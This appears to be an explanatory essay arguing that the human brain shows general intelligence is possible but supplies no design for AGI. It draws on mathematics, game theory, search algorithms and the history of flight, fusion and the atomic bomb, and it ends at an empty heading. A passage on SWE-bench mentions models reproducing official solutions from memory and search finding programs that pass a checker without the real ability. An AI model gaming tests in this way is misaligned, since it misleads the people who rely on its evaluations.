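# Why the existence of human intelligence does not give us a design for AGI

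## What an existence proof shows and what it leaves open

A combination lock with six numbered wheels has a million possible codes, and exactly one opens it. An owner who has forgotten the code still knows that it exists, so a complete search is guaranteed to succeed, but this knowledge rules out none of the million candidates. Finding the code by trying them without repeats would take about 500,000 tries on average, or about seventeen days of nonstop work at three seconds a try.

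Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, though definitions differ. People do this work with a brain, so a physical object can have general intelligence. For this reason AI researchers sometimes call the brain an *existence proof*, a demonstration that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. The term means a strict proof in mathematics, but in engineering it means a working example, such as the brain. The question is how much anyone can infer from that example about building a machine.

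### Designs, recipes and searches

An engineer could build AGI from either a design or a recipe. A *design* is an account of a system's parts and how they produce its behaviour, complete enough to build from. A *recipe* is a set of instructions that yields a working system without having to explain how it works. Bakers leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, so they had a recipe for risen dough but no design. There is a recipe for human intelligence too, since parents produce new general intelligences by having and raising children, without needing a theory of the brain. But most of this process happens inside a human body, and nobody can simply carry it over to a computer.

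Early AI researchers mostly hoped for a design. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman stated the field's working hypothesis: human thinking is information processing in the nervous system, its processes are ultimately "perfectly explicable", and programmers can get a digital computer to carry out any process "thus explicated". *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage as an early case of sliding from the claim that thinking is computation to the claim that we can build it. The 1963 wording is a little more careful than that, since it requires a process to be explained before it can be programmed. But the hypothesis includes no estimate of how long the explaining would take or what it would cost.

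Someone with neither a design nor a recipe has to *search*, which means trying candidates until one passes a test. A search can be blind or guided. The lock's owner searches blindly, because a code with five correct digits fails the same way as a code with none. If each wheel clicked faintly at its correct digit, ten tries per wheel would be enough, or sixty in all. The code exists in both cases, but feedback on partial success cuts the search from a million tries to sixty.

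Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a case of this in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. In its early days, the company tried to get a program to learn Pong, the table-tennis video game, from only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. People play Pong from the screen, so there was already a working example. For months (Hassabis remembered six, then thought it might have been two), the program lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. While every game ended that way, the score was little help in telling better attempts from worse ones. Then the program won a point, and after that it began to win games. Hassabis said that once researchers have a foothold, they can usually make progress from there.

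### A working example is not a theorem

A mathematical proof can establish with certainty that a number with a precisely stated property exists, even if it gives no way of finding the number. We know about a working example such as human intelligence by observing it, and it comes with many features whose importance nobody knows in advance. A person has a brain made of neurons and supplied with blood, as well as a body, a childhood and usually some schooling. Any of these might be essential to general intelligence or irrelevant to it.

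People can examine a working example. Hassabis said at Stanford that he studied neuroscience partly for "inspiration for algorithmic ideas", and engineers like him have taken hints of this kind from the brain. In an interview with Harry Stebbings (transcript on Versolexis), he said that people learn all their lives, while the AI systems he was discussing learned little after their developers had finished training them. He thought the brain probably manages this partly by replaying the day's memories during sleep, and that machines might need something similar. Yet by his account, researchers with a working example and a plausible hint about its mechanism still had no method for adding new learning to a system that had already taken months to train.

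The definition of AGI also affects what the brain is an example of. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, so the brain fits by definition. He chose that standard because the brain is the only thing known to meet it. Van Rooij and colleagues emphasise generality. Their example is a chess player who can also work out why an opponent has stormed out of the room, and who later uses the scene in a novel. They also note that people use "AGI" both for a system that performs tasks of every kind and for one that realises human-level cognition. These are different targets, because a machine could perform the tasks while reasoning quite unlike a person.

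In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), the psychologist Steven Pinker raised a related difficulty in a dispute with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor had illustrated the powers of the human mind with episodes from the history of science. Pinker objected that thousands of scientists achieved those results over centuries, with instruments, mathematics and journals, and that a typical person working alone would probably not have reached them. The relevant existence proof for AGI therefore depends on what the term means. If it means a machine that can do what one educated adult can do, there are billions of working examples, but if it means a machine that can do what the whole of science has done, the working example is a civilisation rather than any single brain.

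### Five claims

Arguments that start from the brain tend to run together five claims:

1. Something has general intelligence.
2. A machine could have it.
3. People can find out how to build such a machine.
4. They can do so at a cost they can pay.
5. They will do so by a given date.

The brain shows that general intelligence exists, but each further claim about AGI needs another premise. A machine could have general intelligence only if the relevant abilities do not depend on something peculiar to living tissue. For people to learn how to build that machine, some line of research open to them has to lead there, and a workable design could go undiscovered indefinitely. The research also has to succeed before the money, data and computing power run out. Predicting when AGI will arrive requires all of these premises, plus estimates of rates such as how fast computing gets cheaper and how often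 researchers have good ideas.

The four claims about machines are nested. If somebody builds an AGI by 2031, then the machine was possible, people were able to find out how to build it, and they could afford to. The reverse inferences don't hold, and modest doubts about each claim add up. Someone who is certain of the claim about the brain, and gives each of the four later claims a 90 per cent chance assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the dated claim a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

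In the Pong episode, Hassabis seems to have had little doubt that a machine could eventually play the game from its pixels, but he did doubt the cost and timing. During the months of defeats, DeepMind was running out of its couple of million dollars, and he began to wonder whether the company had started ten or twenty years too early. The existence of human Pong players gave no indication of how much success would cost or when it would come.

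### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists cite the brain to show that AGI is attainable. Hassabis told Stebbings that it is "the only existence proof we have" that general intelligence is possible. Asked next how close AGI was, he said there was "a very good chance" of it arriving within five years. That forecast has a separate basis, though a listener could easily take his first answer as support for it. Hassabis said that when he and Shane Legg were starting DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated the growth of computing and the progress of algorithms, arrived at about twenty years, and have stayed roughly on track. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he was saying by May 2026 that AGI could come in four years or sooner, because of growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. One can accept his claims about the brain and reject the extrapolation, or the reverse.

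An inference from a working example is sometimes right, and when it is, the added premise is worth identifying. One example is Hassabis's account of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Proteins in the body fold in milliseconds, so, as he put it at Stanford, "somehow physics has solved this". He then added the idea that the problem has a structure which a neural network could learn and use to guide a search. Experimenters had determined about 150,000 protein structures in fifty years, and by his account most people thought that enough data and the right algorithms were at least ten or twenty years away. AlphaFold worked anyway, and DeepMind released predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. Nobody could have learned from watching cells fold proteins that 150,000 examples would be enough.

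Sceptics point out that knowing a thing is possible is far from having it. Van Rooij and colleagues use a line from Fodor as the epigraph to the outline of their argument: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." They cite page 27 of his 2005 reply to Pinker in *Mind & Language*.

That dispute was about explaining the human mind, not building AGI. In a 2000 book, Fodor had argued that the familiar kind of computation cannot account for abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which a person picks out from everything they believe only what is relevant to a problem. Pinker replied that a different kind of computation might manage it, using networks of many units that each represent a possible state of affairs. The units raise or lower one another's activity until the network settles into a consistent interpretation. Some hybrids of these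 networks also handle logical structure, and Pinker wrote that Fodor had not shown such hybrids to be "impossible in principle". Fodor's remark reads like a retort to that sentence. Pinker seems to be right on the narrow point, because rebutting a claim of impossibility only requires showing a possibility. Fodor's remark has more force against anyone who treats that possibility as an established explanation.

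Pinker also complained that he could not tell whether Fodor meant that a standard kind of computer cannot compute what people compute at all, or only that it cannot do so with human speed and efficiency. Only the first claim would count against the possibility of a machine with general intelligence, at least a machine of that kind. Flying pigs are an imperfect comparison for AGI because nobody has ever seen a pig fly, whereas general intelligence exists in at least one form.

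Van Rooij and colleagues use Fodor's line for their own argument. They grant, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is computation, which implies that some program generates human behaviour. They then treat building a human-like AI as a search through the space of possible programs, and argue that this search is intractable, meaning that the time and data it needs grow astronomically as the situations the program must handle become more complex. So they agree with Hassabis that a machine could have general intelligence, but disagree with him about how much time and data it would take to find the right program. Fodor's distinction alone doesn't establish that the search is intractable, so they offer a theorem about learning from samples of human behaviour. Without that theorem or some other argument for intractability, the gap between principle and practice is a reason to seek more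 evidence about how hard the search is, but it doesn't tell us what that evidence would show.

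## Knowing that a solution exists, and finding it, in mathematics and computing

Mathematicians have two ways of proving that something exists. A *constructive proof* produces the thing or gives a method for producing it, while a non-constructive proof shows only that it must exist. Until the late nineteenth century nearly all proofs were constructive. In the 1890s David Hilbert proved several theorems about polynomials (expressions such as x² + 3x − 1) without building the objects he said existed. According to a well-known story, his colleague Paul Gordan complained that "this is not mathematics, it is theology".

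One of those theorems concerns a set of polynomials that never all equal zero at the same point, even when the variables can be complex numbers. Hilbert showed that one can always multiply each of them by some further polynomial so that the results add up to exactly 1. For example, x and x − 1 can be multiplied by 1 and −1. His proof gave no general way of finding the multipliers. In 1926 Grete Hermann proved an upper limit on the powers that the multipliers need to contain. This limit leaves only finitely many unknown coefficients, which one can find by solving a finite system of linear equations. The system can be enormous, but the method always works.

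### An irrational power

An irrational number, such as √2, is one that is not a ratio of two whole numbers. In 1953 Dov Jarden published a proof, a few lines long, that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let q be √2 raised to the power √2. Either q is rational or it isn't.

- If q is rational, then √2 raised to the power √2 is the example.
- If q is irrational, then raise q itself to the power √2. The two exponents multiply, √2 × √2 = 2, so the result is (√2)² = 2, which is rational. The example is then q raised to the power √2.

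One of these two examples must be right, but the proof doesn't show which. Choosing between them requires the answer to a single yes-or-no question, whether q is rational. A much harder theorem, which Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved in 1934, shows that q is irrational, so the second example is right.

There is also an easy constructive proof. Since log₂ 9 is the power to which 2 must be raised to get 9, √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is the square root of 9, which is 3. The exponent log₂ 9 is irrational, because if it were a ratio m/n of positive whole numbers, then 2ᵐ would equal 9ⁿ, and an even number would equal an odd one.

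### The first player wins at Hex

The gap between knowing that a solution exists and finding it can be much wider when there are more than two candidates. Piet Hein invented the board game Hex in 1942, and John Nash rediscovered it a few years later. Black and White take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, with Black going first. Each player owns two opposite edges of the board and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. A full board always contains exactly one such chain, so the game cannot end in a draw. In any finite two-player game without draws, dice or hidden information, one player must have a winning strategy.

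Nash proved by contradiction that this player is Black. Suppose White had a winning strategy. Black could place a first stone anywhere, ignore it, and then play as if moving second, using White's strategy. If the strategy required a cell that Black already held, Black could play on any empty cell instead. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so Black would be sure to win. But both players cannot be sure to win, so White has no winning strategy and Black must have one.

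The only strategy in this argument is White's, and it does not exist, so the proof contains nothing a player can use. Researchers have had to find winning strategies by other means, one board size at a time. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that researchers have found every winning first move for boards up to 9×9, and four for the 10×10 board. Nobody has an explicit winning strategy for boards of arbitrary size, or even knows one winning first move. The usual board is 11×11 and allows roughly 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ positions.

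The existence proof is equally short for every board, but the time needed to find a solution rises steeply with board size. A University of Alberta group reported in 2010 that its solver could settle all the openings on a 7×7 board in ten minutes and all those on an 8×8 board in thirty hours. On a 9×9 board it could settle many openings, but each took up to a month.

Comparing Hex with a close relative, Bridg-It, shows how little the proof that a winning strategy exists reveals about how hard it is to find one. In Bridg-It, players draw short lines between dots and again try to connect opposite sides. Nash's argument applies there too. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (Demer and Selinger, 2025) shows that the two games belong to one family and differ only in how many potential connections an empty space can belong to, which is at most two in Bridg-It and at most three in Hex. An efficient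 algorithm can determine who is winning any Bridg-It position. For Hex the same task is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. That result covers arbitrary positions on ever larger boards. It makes an efficient method for every position unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a simple winning strategy from the empty board.

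A program can play well enough for most purposes without a strategy that is certain to win. On large boards such as 19×19, people were still better than computers until October 2019, when a program called Mootwo beat the top-rated player on a popular games site. Its makers had no strategy that was certain to win.

### Equilibria that always exist

Nash is better known for another existence theorem. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player in a game has a strategy, and nobody could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random in this way. The only difficulty is finding one.

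In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems with this type of difficulty, called PPAD. Imagine a building with one-way doors, where every room has at most one entrance and one exit. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. You can never return to a room you have visited, because it would need a second entrance, or a first one if it is the starting room. The building is finite, so you must eventually reach a room without an exit. This proves that such a room exists and also gives a method for finding it, which is to keep walking.

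The walk can be too long to complete in practice. In PPAD problems, each room is numbered with, say, 300 binary digits, and a short program computes which rooms lie before and after it. A description of a few pages can therefore define a building with 2³⁰⁰ rooms, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. PPAD consists of the problems that one can efficiently translate into finding the end of such a walk. Some of these buildings have shortcuts, but nobody has found a method that is fast for all of them.

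Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium in games with three or more players is *PPAD-complete* (they considered approximations because the exact probabilities can be irrational). This means that the problem belongs to the class PPAD, and that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed the same for two players. There is an efficient method for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but the existence theorem covers both these games and the harder ones, as with Hex and Bridg-It.

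Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, this would only mean that equilibria are hard to find in some games. A particular game could still have an equilibrium that is easy to spot, as rock-paper-scissors does. Designing AGI is likewise a single problem rather than an endless family of problems, so this kind of result would not show that it is hard.

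### Networks that can represent almost anything

An existence theorem about neural networks comes up often in arguments over AGI. The simplest kind of network takes a list of numbers x and computes g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b). The entries of A, b and C are its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs using one row of A, adds the matching entry of b, and applies a fixed curve σ to the result. C then combines the units' results into an output.

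The *universal approximation theorem* applies if σ is continuous and not a polynomial. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε above zero, some number of hidden units and some choice of weights will keep g(x) within ε of f(x) everywhere in that range. If what a person does were such a function from inputs to outputs, some network would match it to within ε.

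*Training* means adjusting the weights automatically so that the network scores better on examples or tasks. The theorem does not give the number of units needed, and it does not involve examples. The six-wheel combination lock shows how much this matters. A network for this lock can have sixty inputs, one for each digit on each wheel, with a value of 1 if the wheel shows that digit and 0 otherwise. The right weights exist even in a tiny network with a single hidden unit, which adds up the six inputs for the correct digits and switches on only if the total is above five and a half.

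Training may not find the weights that let a network recognise the code to a lock. If one code in a million opens the lock, a thousand codes chosen at random, each labelled "opens" or "stays shut", have a 99.9 per cent chance of all being failures. A network that always answers "stays shut" then fits the examples perfectly, so training has nothing to correct. On many other problems training does find good weights, usually because partly right answers score better than wrong ones. Researchers learned this by experiment, and had no reason to expect it from the theorem that good weights exist.

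Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, raise this objection and add two more. The theorem covers fixed functions over a bounded range, whereas people keep meeting new kinds of situations. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that human behaviour has one. They accept that the theorem shows that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. They also argue that AGI is impossible, but the theorem doesn't show whether training will succeed or fail, so their case has to rest on separate claims about what mathematics can model.

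### Getting a route out of yes-or-no answers

Knowing that a solution exists is seldom enough to find it, but a series of such facts can be. Suppose a village has six streets and five junctions, named Home, Bakery, Church, Dock and School. You want a route from Home to School, but instead of a map you have a list of the streets and a neighbour who will answer only one kind of question: is there still a route if this street is closed?

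The procedure goes through the streets in turn, closing each one. If the answer is yes, the street stays closed until the end, and if it is no, the street reopens.

| Street you propose to close | Is there still a route? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Church–School | Yes | Stays closed |
| Home–Bakery | Yes | Stays closed |
| Home–Church | No | Opens again |
| Bakery–Church | No | Opens again |
| Bakery–Dock | No | Opens again |
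| Dock–School | No | Opens again |

The four open streets form a route from Home to School through Church, Bakery and Dock. Home–Church–School would have been quicker. The neighbour never described any part of the route that the procedure found. With 300 streets, the procedure would take 300 questions, although there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of streets.

The closures have to accumulate from one question to the next. If you asked about each street separately, with the other five open, the neighbour would answer yes all six times, because this village has a way around any single closure. You would then have six true answers that a route exists, but almost no information about which way to go.

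The same trick works on much harder problems. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, and about three billion users can form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ groups of 300. If someone could tell you, each time you removed a user, whether such a group still remained, you could find one by asking a single question per user.

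Nobody has such an informant, and a fast program for answering the yes-or-no question would be as great a discovery as a fast program for finding the group. The question of whether such programs exist is equivalent to the *P versus NP* problem, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow's example is one of tens of thousands of problems so closely related that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

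The existence of the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not which parts or abilities it can do without. Some human cases provide a little of that information. People who are blind from birth have general intelligence, so it doesn't require sight, and people who are deaf from birth show that it doesn't require hearing. Together, these cases don't show whether someone could do without both. Helen Keller's case comes closer to showing that, since she lost both senses at nineteen months and went on to write a dozen books. To find a design this way, an engineer would need hundreds of answers like these about the parts of a possible machine.

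### Searching through every program

A test for solutions can take the place of an informant. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method, now known as universal search, that solves any problem without insight into it, as long as there is a reliable way to check solutions and some program can produce one.

The method runs every possible program in rounds and gives shorter programs more time. In round k, each program of L bits, where L is at most k, runs for 2^(k − L) steps, and the checker examines any result. Each extra bit halves a program's time. The programs come from a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so round k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

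Suppose the best program for the problem is L bits long and takes T steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round that allows it T steps, where k is about L + log₂ T. The rounds up to that point take a total of 2^L × T steps, to within a small factor. Levin's search is therefore slower than the best program by a factor of about 2^L, even if no one has ever thought of that program.

For a program of 20 bits, the search takes about a million times as long as the program itself, so a solution that the program could produce in one second would take the search twelve days. For 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text, the factor is about 10³⁰, and the search would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. For 1,000 bits the factor is about 10³⁰¹, and most useful programs are far longer than that.

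To a theorist, the factor is only a constant, because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. So in Fortnow's example, if any fast program exists for finding groups of mutual friends, Levin's search is also fast by the theorist's definition whenever there is a group to find, and anyone could write that search down today. Fortnow mentions that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and Levin's search could be such an algorithm.

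The result also depends on the checker, because the search stops at the first program that passes. Landgrebe and Smith describe faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that AI companies used as a standard measure. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, including tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. In February 2026 it stopped reporting results on the set. Levin's search would be especially prone to the second fault, where a program passes without the ability that the test was meant to detect. Such a program may be much shorter than one with the ability, and the search would then reach it first.

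### The information in "at least one works"

Information theory can measure how much we learn from being told only that a solution exists. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that something with probability p is true gives log₂(1/p) bits, so less probable facts give more information.

Suppose that a design consists of 300 yes-or-no decisions, so there are N = 2³⁰⁰ possible designs, and that each one works with probability 1/N, independently of the others. The probability that none works is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is very close to 1/e, or 0.37. The probability that at least one works is therefore about 0.63. Learning that at least one works provides log₂(1/0.63), or about 0.66 bits, of information, while picking out one particular design takes 300 bits.

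Learning that a working design exists raises each design's chance of working only from 1/N to about 1.58/N. An engineer who draws designs at random is in practically the same position as before.

More surprising news doesn't help much either. Suppose someone thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that any design works. Learning that one does would give them about 10 bits of information, and each design would become a thousand times more likely to work than they had thought. This would correct their estimate of whether a working design exists, but all 2³⁰⁰ designs would still be equally likely, so it would still take 300 bits to name one.

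The model assumes that working designs are extremely rare and randomly scattered, and either assumption could be wrong. If 2²⁰⁰ of the designs worked, a random draw would succeed about once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, and an engineer would need only 100 bits of guidance. If designs close to a working one partly worked, an engineer could improve a poor design step by step, which is roughly how evolution searched. One working example is compatible with all these cases. The 300 questions about the street map were much more effective because each answer could provide up to one bit of information about the route.

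An existence proof guarantees that a complete search will succeed, provided that there is a way to list the candidates and a test that recognises a solution. A forgotten lock code, for example, can be found by trying every combination. Without the existence proof, the same search might go on forever. Under these conditions, the only obstacle to finding the solution is the time and resources the search requires.

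Searching through a list of candidates finds a solution only if the list contains one and we have a test that recognizes it. Either condition can fail. Nobody can test a Hex strategy for all board sizes by playing it out, because there are infinitely many sizes, so we would need a proof that it works. For AGI, a computer can list every possible program in order of length, since each program is a string of bits. One of them will be an AGI only if some program can have general intelligence, which the existence of the brain alone doesn't prove. Testing the programs is harder than listing them, because people disagree about what would count as AGI, and examining even one candidate thoroughly could take months.

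### What moved in 2026

AI systems solved a large number of famous open problems in 2026, but P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had left it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P and NP differ, and he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Such a proof would have to show that every fast algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A reader named Patrick replied that a few hundred years ago people could have said much the same about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, since its proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, yet mathematicians proved it.

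A computer can quickly check a proposed Nash equilibrium, so if P equalled NP, it could also find one quickly. A proof that equilibria are hard to find would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. As of December 2026, no one has proved that they differ, so the hardness of finding equilibria remains a well-supported belief.

There was a great deal of progress on neighbouring problems. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models, with solutions to 372 open problems. Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that the model had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to being solved. Later that month, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis was that a standard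 search problem in NP, finding a setting of n on-off switches that satisfies a long list of logical conditions, takes at least 2 to the power cn steps for some fixed c above zero. The disproof means that for any such c, however small, some method is faster on large problems. The number of steps could still grow far too quickly for P to equal NP, but a widely used assumption about the minimum number of steps a search needs was wrong.

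In November OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP and VNP differ, which is the counterpart of P versus NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. OpenAI also showed that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. This exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Everyone knew that ω had a definite value. It could not be below 2, and Volker Strassen had shown in the late 1960s that it was below 3, but nobody had known what it was. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. He had never expected a proof that it was more than 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. The people who understood these problems best had misjudged how far away the answers were, and in one case what the answer was.

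Proofs are nearly ideal for search. A proof in a formal language is a string of symbols, and a program such as Lean can check every step. Mathematicians have been able to list and test such strings for decades, but a blind search through them would have been hopeless. The models of 2026 added much better guidance about where to look.

One of the October results closed an old gap but opened a new one. The problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly seventy years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the minimum to five by constructing a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured with four, and Jaan Parts later reduced the network to 509 points. OpenAI's model raised the minimum to six, with a proof that has been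 checked in Lean. The model showed that any colouring with five colours would imply another, more regular one, which is impossible. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had at first assumed that the model searched for a larger network.

A 1951 theorem by Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős implies that if five colours are not enough for the whole plane, they are not enough for some finite network of points. Such a network therefore exists, but the model's proof doesn't construct it. A computer that lists finite networks and tests each one will eventually find one, but the theorem doesn't show whether it has a thousand points or 10³⁰.

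## What it is worth to know that something can be done

Measured in bits, the news that a working design exists is worth very little to someone who has to produce one. Yet Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He compared science to codebreaking in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The most important thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it isn't gibberish, so senders sometimes mix in meaningless messages.

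Wiener concluded that the only secret of the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that it could be built. Once scientists were sure of that, he expected others to build one within "merely a few years anywhere in the world". He gave no calculation for the fifty per cent, which is best read as a figure of speech. He also stated an easily overlooked condition: the necessary talent and laboratories already existed in many countries.

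### How one fact can change a research programme

The bit count measures how far knowing that something can be done narrows down the design. That knowledge can still decide whether people look for a design. Suppose a project costs £100 million and would be worth £500 million if it succeeded. Its backers see a 30 per cent chance that the goal is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that their team would reach it if it is. The overall chance of success is 12 per cent, which makes the project worth £60 million on average, so they turn it down. Then somebody else demonstrates a working example. The chance rises to 40 per cent and the average value to £200 million, so the backers fund the project, although they know no more than before about how to do it.

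Knowing that something can be done also affects how long people persist. Suppose researchers start out thinking their goal is equally likely to be possible or impossible, and that if it is possible, they have a 10 per cent chance of success each year. After ten years of failure, they should put the chance that it is possible at about 26 per cent, and their chance of success in the eleventh year at under 3 per cent. If they had already seen it done, they would know it was possible, and the ten years of failure would be evidence only against their method.

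A working example also refutes any theory that says it is impossible, but some pessimistic theories are compatible with the example. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against flying machines big enough to carry people. Doubling every dimension of a flyer multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. Birds were consistent with this argument, since the heaviest that fly weigh around 20 kilograms. Two months later the Wright brothers flew a machine that weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. Newcomb had assumed that a large flyer would be a scaled-up copy of a small one, but the Wrights' biplane was built differently from a bird, out of cloth, spruce and wire.

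If Wiener was right, people should be quick to reproduce what they have seen done. In four well-known cases the delay varies enormously.

| Working example | What people built | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | The Wright brothers' aeroplane, December 1903 | All of human history, or 104 years from the first modern design (1799) |
| The Sun | No fusion power station as of 2026 | 106 years so far, from the first good guess about what powers the Sun (1920) |
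| The American atomic bomb, July 1945 | The Soviet atomic bomb, August 1949 | Four years |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Four months |

### Birds and aeroplanes

Many early inventors copied the visible motion of birds and built flapping wings. A bird's wing holds the bird up and drives it forward in the same motion, which makes it hard to notice that these are two separate jobs. The English engineer George Cayley separated them in a 1799 design with a fixed wing for lift, paddles for propulsion and a tail for stability and steering. He later measured lift with a surface on the end of a whirling arm, and in 1853 one of his gliders carried a man, reputedly his coachman, across a Yorkshire valley. Nobody could yet build an engine light enough to power such a machine.

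Wilbur and Orville Wright started in 1899 by reading what earlier experimenters had published. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from the published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wing shapes. They found that a standard figure for air pressure, in use since the eighteenth century, was about 50 per cent too high. They also had to develop a theory of propellers, a part no bird has, and make hundreds of glides to teach themselves to fly.

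The Wright brothers may have learned one detail from birds. Wilbur wrote in 1900 that buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their own machines by twisting the wings. But four decades later Orville couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. He remembered that they would work out a principle and then watch to see whether birds used it. He compared learning flight from birds to learning magic from a magician, whose trick is easy to see once you know what to look for.

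French aviators later had a much more useful example. By early 1908 they could take off and fly a circuit, but their machines turned clumsily. That August, Wilbur Wright demonstrated smooth banked turns near Le Mans, with Louis Blériot among the spectators. Less than a year later, Blériot flew across the Channel in a monoplane with twisting wings. The French had been able to read most of the details in accounts of the Wrights' gliders since 1903 and of their patent by 1906, but the demonstration convinced them that those details mattered.

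### The Sun and controlled fusion

In 1920 Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the reactions. Physicists then had a working example of fusion and a correct explanation of it, but they still didn't have a design for a power station, because the Sun's method depends on its size. The Sun's gravity holds the fuel together, and the fuel burns so slowly that a cubic metre of the core gives off only about a tenth as much heat as an electric kettle. Engineers need a faster reaction, so most use heavier forms of hydrogen. They have to heat this fuel to 100 million degrees or more, compared with 15 million in the Sun's core, and hold it in place without the Sun's gravity.

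The first hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, showed that people could release large amounts of fusion energy on Earth, though they needed an atomic bomb to start the reaction. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy out of a fuel pellet (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered (2.05 megajoules), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an experimental reactor in France, is still under construction in 2026. Knowing that fusion powers the Sun gave physicists a reason to persist for a century, but they had to learn from their own experiments how to confine the fuel.

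### The Soviet bomb

The best evidence for Wiener's claim may come from the German physicists whom the British held at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic, and his first explanation of how an atomic bomb could work required far too much uranium. Eight days later, with no new information except news reports, he gave his colleagues a lecture in which the physics was roughly right.

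In 1942, before any atomic bomb existed, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. His letter and spies' reports prompted a small one the following year. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the former head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme. As Wiener expected, the news that a bomb could be built settled whether to fund a large project.

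Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work, but the design of the first Soviet bomb came mostly from espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet scientists also had the Smyth Report, a general account of how the American project had worked, which the US government published within a week of Hiroshima. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

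The Soviet crash programme took four years, even though its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had a stolen design. The Manhattan Project started with neither and took just under three. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952, France until 1960 and China until 1964. These dates reflect when governments chose to begin as well as how difficult the work was, but Wiener's "few years anywhere in the world" was too short.

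### From o1 to R1

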